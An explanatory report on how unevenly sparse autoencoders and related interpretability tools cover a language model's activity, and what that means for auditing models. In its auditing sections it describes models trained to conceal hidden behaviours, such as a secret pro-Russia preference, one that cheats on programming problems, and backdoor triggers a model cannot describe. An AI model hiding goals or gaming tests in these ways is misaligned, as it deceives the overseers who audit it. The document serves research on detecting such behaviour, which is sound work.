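# Uneven interpretability coverage across inputs, positions and modalities, and what it means for auditing AI models

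## What it means for part of a model's activity to be explained

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. Much of this work concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People can't read a trained model's inner workings directly, so researchers build tools that break its internal activity into parts a person can examine. These tools capture some of the activity almost perfectly and some of it barely at all. Coverage is the amount of a model's activity that a tool accounts for, by some stated measure. It can vary with the kind of text, the position within the text and whether the input is text or an image. This variation matters to anyone who uses the tools to check a model for hidden faults.

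### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models that read images split each image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from these activations. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers and fewer than 5,000 numbers in each list, so a document of a thousand tokens produces 42,000 lists.

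Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which passes to the later layers. Researchers can attach an interpretability tool to the output of either part or to the residual stream.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2022 and 2023 to read activations one number at a time, on the theory that each number (each "neuron") stands for something. This mostly failed. Shu and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. On that view, researchers should look for these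 directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns such directions. It takes in an activation *x* and rebuilds it as a sum of a few of them. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use, the two steps are:

*h* = σ(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

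Sae(*x*) = *Dh* + *b*

The first line is the encoder. The matrix *W* compares the activation *x* with a long list of learned patterns, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The output, *h*, is a much longer list than *x*, but most of its entries are zero. Each entry of *h* is a latent, and a latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *D* is the direction for one latent, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's value in *h*. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary.

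SAE designs differ mainly in σ. The oldest uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros. TopK keeps only the *k* largest entries, so every token gets the same number of active latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so the number can vary from token to token. Training minimizes the squared length of *x* − Sae(*x*), while either a penalty on activity or a hard limit like TopK's keeps the number of active latents small. Shu and colleagues point out that without such a constraint, an SAE could rebuild its input without disentangling anything.

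The dictionaries are large. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, ranging from about 16,000 latents to about a million. Many latents have a recognisable meaning. For example, researchers found one for sycophantic praise in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates strongly on phrases like "a generous and gracious man".

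The reconstruction error, *x* − Sae(*x*), is the part of *x* that the sum fails to rebuild. Engels and colleagues call this error dark matter, and separate the part that a linear function of *x* can predict from the rest.

One dictionary can reconstruct some activations better than others. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one latent may be active. The activation (3, 4) is exactly five times the third direction, so the error is zero. For (4, 3), the third direction is still the best choice, at strength 4.8, but the reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84), which leaves out about 8% of the activation's squared length. The two activations are equally long, but the dictionary has no direction that points along (4, 3).

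### Measures of coverage

The standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

FVU = mean of ‖*x* − Sae(*x*)‖² ÷ mean of ‖*x* − μ‖²

where μ is the average activation, ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, and both means run over all the tokens in the test. A score of 0 is a perfect reconstruction. A score of 1 is no better than giving the same answer, μ, for every token. Many papers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE) instead, which is one minus FVU.

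Papers do not all compute FVE the same way. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, divides the squared error by the squared length of *x*, without subtracting the mean. Pooled over many tokens, that denominator equals the variance plus the squared length of μ, so the same errors give a higher score whenever μ is not zero. If μ made up half of the squared length, an SAE that scores 90% with the mean subtracted would score 95% without subtracting it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in place of its squared length, so an error that is identical on every token does not lower the score. Scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking the definitions.

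A bigger difficulty is that "explained" here means rebuilt, whether or not anyone understands the pieces. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and tested whether SAEs would find them. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. The artificial directions occurred independently, which real ones do not, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real models. But the team also trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while keeping the dictionary close to its random starting directions. One of these still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the same design with full training.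 A good FVE is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts, especially the rare ones.

The second measure, L0, is the average number of active latents per token. Allowing more active latents can lower FVU but makes the explanation of each token longer and less readable, so an FVU means little without its L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with L0 targets from 10 to 150. L0 does not show which latents are active or whether they make sense to a person.

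Both numbers describe only the activation. To test whether the missing part affects the model's predictions, researchers replace *x* with Sae(*x*), run the later layers on the substitute, and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Lieberum and colleagues call the rise "delta LM loss", and Delisle and Tan call it "splice cost". This report calls it "loss increase". An increase of 0.1 means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 10%.

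Loss increase and FVU can lead to different conclusions. Lieberum and colleagues warn that FVU does not measure how an error affects the model's predictions. They found FVU roughly comparable at all three places in a layer, but the loss increase was consistently higher for the residual stream. They suspect this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas any single attention or MLP output contributes only a little to it.

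Some papers convert the loss increase into a percentage called the loss recovered. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, defines it on a scale where 0 is the loss with the activation set to zero and 1 is the loss of the intact model. This scale can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because zeroing an activation may completely ruin the model's predictions. For example, if the loss were 2.0 for the intact model, 12.0 with the activation zeroed and 2.5 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered would be 95%, even though the probability of the correct token would have dropped by about 39% on a typical token.

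Even the plain loss increase measures only what affects next-token prediction on the text the researchers used. If the missing part of an activation matters in one conversation in ten thousand, it will hardly change the average. The measure is also noisy. When Lieberum and colleagues broke it down by position in the text, they had trouble telling how much position mattered.

### Saliency maps and audits

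A saliency map explains a model differently, by giving each part of the input a score that is meant to show how much it mattered to the output. For example, a map over a chest X-ray might highlight the area behind a diagnosis. One common method calculates how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Another covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. A saliency map does not reconstruct the model's activity, so FVU does not apply to it. Researchers can instead test whether the highlighted parts drove the output, and a method may pass that test on some images or for some groups of patients and fail it on others.

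An auditor investigates whether a model has hidden goals, biases or other behaviour that its developer has not disclosed. The auditor can question the model, search its training data, or look inside it with SAEs or newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. Google DeepMind's web page for *Gemma Scope* lists hallucinations, biases and manipulation among the concerns SAEs might help with. Gaps in coverage hurt an auditor most when the search finds nothing. A latent for deception gives the auditor a lead whatever else the SAE's dictionary missed, but if no such latent turns up, the auditor needs to know how well the dictionary covered the places where deception might have been.

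### How an average hides a gap

Published scores rarely help with that, because they pool all the tokens. A region is any subset of the cases, such as all the French text or the first ten tokens of every document. If regions divide up all the tokens without overlap, the total squared error is the sum of the regions' errors. The total variance is also the sum of the regions' variances, provided that each is measured from the same global average μ. The total FVU is therefore an average of the regions' FVUs, weighted by each region's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan use the same arithmetic to split FVU between directions instead of groups of tokens.

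Suppose region A holds 95% of the variance and region B the other 5%:

| Region | Share of variance | FVU | Contribution to total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| A and B together | 1.00 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The total FVU is 0.049, so a paper about this SAE would correctly report that it explains 95% of the variance. But the SAE leaves 60% of the variance in region B unexplained, and B supplies about three fifths of all the error. Readers couldn't learn this from the total, which is compatible with an FVU as high as 0.98 in a region of B's size if the SAE is perfect everywhere else.

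The weights are shares of variance, which can differ greatly from shares of tokens. B might contain 30% of the tokens but only 5% of the variance, if its activations lie closer to μ than A's do. The reverse happens when a handful of tokens have extremely large values, known as massive activations, and so dominate the total variance. Reconstruction error in training follows the same weights, so an SAE gains as much from cutting A's FVU from 0.02 to about 0.004 as from halving B's from 0.60 to 0.30. Either change lowers the total FVU by 0.015.

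Averages of the loss increase have the same weakness, except that they count each token equally. Reporting the spread helps somewhat. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its measures beside the mean, which would show that some tokens fare much worse than others, but not which ones. Finding those tokens requires choosing regions and scoring each one.

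### Uneven, stable, decision-relevant

Someone who has done this and found a region like B needs evidence for three separate claims before concluding that the region contains something important that the tool cannot detect. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Comparing regions on the same measure shows whether coverage is uneven. Lieberum and colleagues compared several kinds of text and found the smallest loss increase on mathematics problems and the largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They attributed the Europarl result to the training text of their SAEs, which was mostly English. If they are right, the gap is specific to those SAEs, and more multilingual training text might close it.

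It also matters whether the unevenness is stable, meaning that the same regions are poorly explained with a larger dictionary, a fresh training run or a different method. Engels and colleagues test this token by token. They multiply a small SAE's squared errors by a single constant and check how closely the result matches a larger SAE's errors. A close match means that both SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

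Even a stable gap may be harmless. A badly covered region matters to an audit only if changing what the tool missed there changes the model's output on the question at issue, and the size of the error does not show whether it would. When Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs from a base model to its chat-tuned version, the reconstructions looked worse by FVU than by loss increase. They guess that tuning had added some chat-specific features with little influence on next-token prediction. Such features might be unimportant, or they might be exactly what an auditor of a chat model is looking for. A gap can also matter in a region with low FVU, since the 2% left over in region A could include the one direction that a particular decision depends on. To find out whether a gap matters, an auditor has to alter the unexplained part and see whether the model's answer changes.

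## Four views of the unexplained remainder

Researchers disagree about what their tools are missing. Some think it is noise, plus concepts that a larger or better-trained dictionary would include. Others think part of it has a structure that SAEs cannot learn at any size. A third view is that how much seems to be missing, and where, depends on how the researcher measures it. Some people who build tools for audits care less about coverage than about whether a tool gives investigators good leads. These views are loose tendencies, and several papers support more than one.

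### The unfinished dictionary

The optimistic view is that an SAE with a larger dictionary would capture the concepts that smaller ones miss. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that each concept has its own direction in the model's activation space. If so, an SAE misses a concept because its dictionary has no entry for it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked from this hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

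A dictionary should gain latents for common concepts first, because a latent lowers the average error in proportion to how often its concept comes up. Templeton and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, a dictionary is more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reaches about one over the number of working latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million, so it was bound to lack many rare concepts, and those absences need no special explanation.

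A dictionary can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

Enlarging a dictionary a hundredfold takes a lot of compute. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) proposes narrowing the training text instead. They argue that broad text forces a fixed number of latents to capture frequent, generic patterns and leaves little room for specialised ones, so they trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. The frequency rule suggests why this should help. Suppose 1% of general text is medical, and a disease's name appears once per 100 million tokens of general text, always in medical passages. In medical text alone, it would appear once per million tokens, so a dictionary would need about a million working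 latents, instead of 100 million, to have an even chance of including it.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, though they concede that a smaller, more purely nonlinear error remains. They also cite a case relevant to auditors, in which SAEs trained on general text lacked latents for a model's refusals while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

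The idea that some of the remainder is noise comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of many sizes on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and fitted the error to a curve of this form:

error = *αn*^*β* + *e*

Here *n* is the number of latents and *β* is negative, so the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the constant *e* stays the same. Including *e* made the curve fit much better, which surprised them. One possibility they raise is that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse directions, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Noise has no recurring directions, so adding latents barely reduces the error it causes. If *e* is all noise, an auditor loses nothing by ignoring it.

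But the shape of the curve cannot show whether the unexplained remainder is noise or structure that SAEs cannot use, and Gao and colleagues do not claim that it can. They warn that an SAE with any reconstruction error may fail to capture the features most relevant to the model's behaviour. They also note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal no structure. So even people who expect larger dictionaries to close most of the gaps do not treat size alone as the goal.

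### Structure that persists

Engels and colleagues started from the same constant term and asked what it could consist of. They drop the assumption that every feature is a direction, and model an activation as

*x* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *wₙyₙ* + Dense(*x*)

Each *y* is a direction and each *w* is its strength, which is zero for most directions on any given token. Dense(*x*) is everything a small set of directions cannot capture. It might be noise, but it might also include nonlinear features.

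Suppose an SAE has learned the *m* most common directions. Its error then comes from the directions it has not yet learned, from Dense(*x*), and from distortions it introduces when representing the *m* learned directions. Adding latents reduces the error from unlearned directions but may barely change the error from the other two sources.

The best argument for this view is that the failures are regular. Engels and colleagues report that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones, and that in middle layers the nonlinear part of the error stays roughly constant as SAEs grow. They conclude that enlarging SAEs may not be the best way to explain more of a model, and suggest changing the design, for example by adding a small component that does not have to be sparse.

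Someone who favours the unfinished dictionary can reply that tokens involving very rare concepts would also stay badly explained until the dictionary became large enough to include those concepts. Persistence over a limited range of sizes therefore doesn't prove that a gap is permanent. The constant nonlinear part is harder to explain this way, because adding latents should steadily reduce any error that comes from missing directions.

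Engels and colleagues suspect, though, that the nonlinear error is mostly distortion introduced by the SAE. If so, a region could remain unexplained because the SAE keeps making the same mistake there, even if the model is doing nothing unusual.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) proposes an alternative to SAEs, partly because SAE features can have "unpredictable coverage gaps". The alternative, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

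That is compatible with the finding that SAE errors are predictable. Engels and colleagues can predict roughly how large the SAE's error will be on a given activation. But an auditor would like to know beforehand which concepts the dictionary lacks, and the size of an error does not reveal that.

Gaps may also differ from tool to tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs may reach information that a model stores nonlinearly, which SAEs might miss. They also worry that NLAs may miss information that the model cannot put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a particular input sets off, might be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it.

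### Gaps that depend on the measure

Much of the evidence for both of these views consists of reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan argue that such scores can be badly misleading in models with massive activations, which can put most of the variance along a single direction. Statisticians call the direction with the most variance the first principal component, or PC1. If PC1 holds a share *w* of the variance, the total score splits in two:

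FVU = *w* × FVU along PC1 + (1 − *w*) × FVU outside PC1

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the FVU outside PC1 is about FVU ÷ (1 − *w*). If *w* is 0.99 and the reported FVU is 0.002, the SAE explains 99.8% of the total variance but leaves 20% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Since *w* varies between models and between layers of one model, one SAE can look better than another merely because its model has larger massive activations.

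*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) raises a similar objection to tests of whether a latent matters. Researchers usually switch the latent off at the token where it is most active, then record how much the model's next-token probabilities change. That token depends on the dictionary. Two SAEs for the same model can have almost identical latents that peak at different tokens, so comparing their effects means comparing two different places in the text. More test text makes the problem worse because it adds places where the peaks can differ.

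Noël made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper, which concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent at all. Measuring every dictionary at the same tokens removed most of the apparent disagreement, so Noël withdrew the conclusion. According to Noël, the paper's argument would be refuted if two SAEs for the same model picked the same tokens, or if they disagreed just as much when measured at shared tokens.

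The two papers describe opposite errors. Delisle and Tan describe a misleadingly good score that hides a real gap, and they still find substantial error outside PC1 after correcting for the problem. That result is consistent with the view that some structure is hard for SAEs to capture. Noël describes a convention that makes dictionaries appear to differ when there may be almost no difference between them. Neither paper claims that all gaps are artefacts.

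### Leads before coverage

An auditor with a specific question may not need a complete account of the model, because a good clue followed by a separate check can be enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes, putting little weight on single details, and confirming any suspicion by other means. In one case, they used this approach to trace a model's Russian answer to an English prompt back to a fault in its training data.

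NLA descriptions would be poor as complete accounts. They contain many false statements about the text the model is reading, and they are so slow to produce that covering every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. An auditor can tolerate these faults because checking a false lead only takes time, and a correct lead may uncover the problem.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) build this attitude into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to disclose them. An investigator agent, a language model with auditing tools, questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if any guess is right, so a tool that provides one good lead can get full credit even if its other leads are bad or it doesn't cover parts of the model.

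The benchmark also gives a reason not to judge tools by scores obtained in isolation. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces relevant evidence but does not help the agent. The agent may hardly use the tool, follow false leads, or have the right evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. With one model that cheats on programming problems, an SAE found latents about the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions, which better coverage would not have fixed.

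The weakness of this view is that an auditor can count a tool's misses only when the hidden behaviours are already known. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what hidden behaviour each model had, but the auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find. Results from planted behaviours give some idea of how often a tool misses similar behaviours, but Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training. When a search for these more diffuse behaviours finds nothing, the auditor still has to ask what the tools could have detected.

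### Persistent gaps and useful leads

The view that some gaps will persist is compatible with the view that audits should put leads first, because the first concerns what a tool can reconstruct and the second is a policy for choosing tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combine something close to both. They point to gaps in SAEs and possible blind spots in NLAs, then judge the two tools by how often auditing agents succeed with them. The first view also supports the second, because if every tool will always leave some regions unexplained, an auditor who insists on full coverage can use none of them.

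The combination works only if a hidden behaviour leaves a trace somewhere that at least one tool covers. A secret loyalty to one country might show up in a latent, in an NLA's description or in the model's answers to policy questions, and the auditor needs only one of these. None of these papers claims that the worst-explained regions hold the content that matters most to a model's decisions. Gao and colleagues come closest when they warn that the features most relevant to behaviour could be missed.

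### Where the views part

The views differ on whether gaps persist, where they lie, how far to trust the measures, whether the unexplained part affects decisions, and what auditors should do. Some of the predictions below appear explicitly in the papers, and the others follow from the papers' arguments.

| | Unfinished dictionary | Persistent structure | Dependence on the measure | Leads before coverage |
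|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistence** | Gaps shrink with larger or better-targeted dictionaries until only noise is left | Many of the same tokens stay badly explained as SAEs grow | Some gaps appear or disappear when the measure changes | Audits can succeed whether or not gaps persist |
| **Location** | Rare concepts, and text unlike the SAE's training data | Activations with dense or nonlinear structure | Directions that carry little of the total variance | Different places for different tools |
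| **Measurement** | Lower error generally means more concepts learned | Total error mixes parts that respond differently to scale | Rankings of dictionaries can change with the convention | Scores in isolation are a poor guide to audit success |
| **Decision relevance** | Missing concepts matter when they come up; noise does not | The lasting part can affect outputs too | The estimate depends on where and how researchers intervene | Following up a lead shows whether it matters |
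| **Use in audits** | Train a dictionary on the domain in question | Add tools that do not share the SAE's limits | Report the measure and the token positions with every score | Choose the tools with which investigators succeed most often |

The most direct conflict is over persistence. One experiment can test both of the first two columns by enlarging the dictionary and checking whether it better explains the tokens that the small one explained badly. The result could still be mixed. O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs left less error than general ones, as the optimists would expect, but a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

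## Do larger dictionaries fix the tokens that smaller ones explain badly?

Larger dictionaries mostly don't fix the tokens that smaller ones explain badly, at least over the range of sizes that Engels and colleagues compared token by token. It is much less clear that no SAE could explain these tokens well. In some cases, adding about a thousand latents trained on one kind of text has closed much of a gap left by a general dictionary.

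### How predictable the errors are

Engels and colleagues used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each to limit the effect of position, since early tokens are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest using R², the share of a quantity's variation that a regression predicts.

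One regression predicts the size of the error from the activation:

‖*x* − Sae(*x*)‖² ≈ *a* · *x* + constant

Here *a* holds one learned weight for each number in *x*. R² was mostly between 70% and 95%, though lower in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the length of the activation or the model's loss on that token, did much worse in all but the first few layers. An activation therefore contains a lot of information about how badly an SAE will reconstruct it.

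Another regression predicts the error itself, direction included:

*x* − Sae(*x*) ≈ *Bx* + constant

*B* is a square matrix of learned weights. R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with *x*, so the error isn't predictable only because SAE reconstructions are too short. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if that were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as *x* and the similarity would be close to 1.

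The regression that bears most directly on dictionary size is the token-by-token comparison of two SAEs:

‖*x* − Sae_large(*x*)‖² ≈ *c* × ‖*x* − Sae_small(*x*)‖²

Engels and colleagues fitted the constant *c* for every pair of dictionary sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using only SAEs with about 60 active latents per token. R² was lower for pairs with a larger gap in size, but it was high for every pair.

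A high R² here means that the pattern of errors persists, but all of the errors can still shrink. If a small SAE has squared errors of 10, 4 and 2 on three tokens and a large one has 5, 2 and 1, R² is 100% even though every error has halved. A few more doublings of the dictionary might then make even the worst token's error negligible. Showing that some tokens will stay badly explained requires evidence that the errors stop shrinking.

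### Linear and nonlinear error

Part of that evidence is the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error at the same layer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give it as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × *n*^(−0.317)

where *n* is the number of latents. According to this formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, one with a million leaves 22%, and one with a billion would leave 19%. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond any dictionary in the data. Shi and colleagues point out that the constant describes a fitted curve and nobody has proved that the error can't go lower.

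The other part comes from splitting the error in two. Engels and colleagues call *Bx*, the part that their regression predicts, linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. They then measure how much of the activation remains unexplained when the linear prediction is added to the SAE's reconstruction:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R² of Sae(*x*) + *Bx* as a prediction of *x*

The reason for the split is that a missing dictionary entry should mostly cause linear error. If a concept has its own direction, well separated from those the SAE has learned, a linear function of *x* can recover what the SAE left out. Distortions the SAE introduces are harder to recover this way because the SAE is a nonlinear function of *x*.

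At a fixed number of active latents, nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, while the linear part shrank. Suppose a small SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the linear map predicts half of that error, so the nonlinear part is 15% of the total variance. If a larger SAE leaves 25% unexplained and the map predicts only 40% of that, the nonlinear part is still 15%. In this example, all of the improvement comes from the linear part, as expected if the new latents were filling in missing concepts. In a sample of 100 individual tokens, linear error also fell with dictionary size, while nonlinear error mostly did not.

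In the four other layers that Engels and colleagues checked, however, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although fewer SAEs were available there and the trend is less certain. Nonlinear FVU also fell when they allowed more active latents per token. The fitted curve for total error levels off above the line for nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain even in a very large dictionary.

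### Are the two parts really different?

A regression will split any error into a predictable part and a remainder, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts differ in other ways. They first tested how well a linear function of the activation *x* could predict each part's squared length. This should work well if the part is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular features, each either off or on at a typical strength, because every active feature then adds a fixed amount to the squared length. The prediction was almost perfect for *x* itself, fairly good for linear error and clearly worse for nonlinear error, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that still lack a latent.

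They also trained a new SAE on each part, choosing an original SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size. The SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error. A language model then wrote a description of each new latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active. These predictions were about five percentage points better for latents from the linear part.

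Both differences are in the expected direction but small. An FVU of 0.59 means the new SAE explained 41% of the variance in an error that supposedly has little for an SAE to learn. But the new SAE may have learned the original SAE's regular mistakes rather than new concepts in the model, because nonlinear error depends on the original SAE's output.

Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part, so nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions.

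The weakest part of this argument is the inference that nonlinear error does not come from missing concepts. Under superposition, directions overlap, and the linear map will recover only part of a missing direction that overlaps with learned ones. The rest counts as nonlinear error even though a new latent could fix it. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the split is relative to one linear predictor, so the remainder need not consist only of nonlinear features.

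Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial activations. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, hid some latents to imitate missing concepts, and added noise to imitate the other sources of error. Their method's estimate of the distortion introduced by the SAE had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount of noise they had added. But the method failed when they built activations from 100,000 random directions instead. Nonlinear error appeared even when they had added no noise, and its amount changed with the number of directions they hid. They note that random directions have also been a poor stand-in for real activations in other work. Still, the flat line in the middle layers is good evidence of lasting nonlinear error only to the extent that the concepts still missing are arranged like the ones SAEs have already found.

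### Attempts to reduce the error

Nonlinear error is unlikely to come from the encoder choosing the wrong latents. Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that builds the reconstruction step by step, adding whichever latent helps most. With the same number of active latents, total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part, which a better choice of latents should have reduced, hardly changed. The remaining possible causes are the directions in the dictionary, the limit on active latents, and structure in the activation that no sum of a few directions can match.

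Using information from elsewhere in the model worked better. The attention and MLP outputs that feed into the residual stream at layer 20 have their own SAEs, as does the residual stream one layer earlier. Reconstructions from these SAEs predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the total error. So at least a little of what looks unexplained at one place in the model is explained at another, though most of it remains unexplained.

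### Where the extra latents go

A larger dictionary can also fail because its extra latents may go to concepts it already covers, a problem that has little to do with nonlinear error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies features that lie along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can cover a circle crudely with a few latents or finely with dozens, and each added latent lowers the error slightly.

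They treat training as a problem of dividing *N* latents between features so as to minimize

*p*₁*L*₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*₂(*n*₂) + …

where *p* is how often a feature occurs, *n* is the number of latents assigned to it, and *L*(*n*) is the loss that remains. For a feature with a single direction, one latent does the whole job, so the next latent goes to the next most common feature. For a curved feature, *L* may keep falling slowly, as *n*^(−*β*). Suppose also that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+*α*)). If *β* is smaller than *α*, refining a common curved feature pays better than learning a rare one, and latents pile up on it. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

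Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured *α* or *β* for a real model. In their toy experiments, SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents when the curved feature varied in strength as well as position, and real features may well vary like that. But if latents do accumulate on curved features, tokens involving rare concepts will stay badly explained even as dictionaries grow, although a single well-placed latent could explain each concept.

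The training procedure can also limit how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combined several SAEs. In one version, each SAE was trained on the error left by the earlier ones. Because the outputs are added together, the combination amounts to one large dictionary. It reconstructed activations better than a single SAE with the same number of latents and a similar number of active latents. Some of a large SAE's error can therefore be avoided without making it larger, and a curve fitted to SAEs trained in the usual way can't establish the minimum error for all dictionaries.

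### Dictionaries for one subject

Training specialised dictionaries is a more direct test of the missing-concept explanation, because it adds latents where the general dictionary is weak. O'Neill and colleagues trained the only specialised SAEs for which anyone has repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error. They used about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared the results with Google's general SAEs for the same layer. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the general SAE's latents on medical text included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an".

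The error that remains is a little less encouraging than O'Neill and colleagues suggest. They report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, and they define this as a share of the activation's total variance, so the nonlinear part of the error grew in absolute terms while the linear part shrank. Specialising seems to have filled in missing directions, as enlarging the dictionary does, only faster. That fits the account of Engels and colleagues and weakens the conclusion that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn everything its domain requires. Some of the improvement may also come from the uniform format of the training examples. No one checked whether the medical tokens that were hardest for the general SAE were the ones that improved.

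Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, left the general SAE untouched and trained a second, small SAE on its errors in one kind of text. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, about five of them active on each token. Adding its output to the original reconstruction gave these shares of variance explained:

| Text | Model | General SAE | With added latents |
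|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Russian | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| UN debates | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 0.756 |

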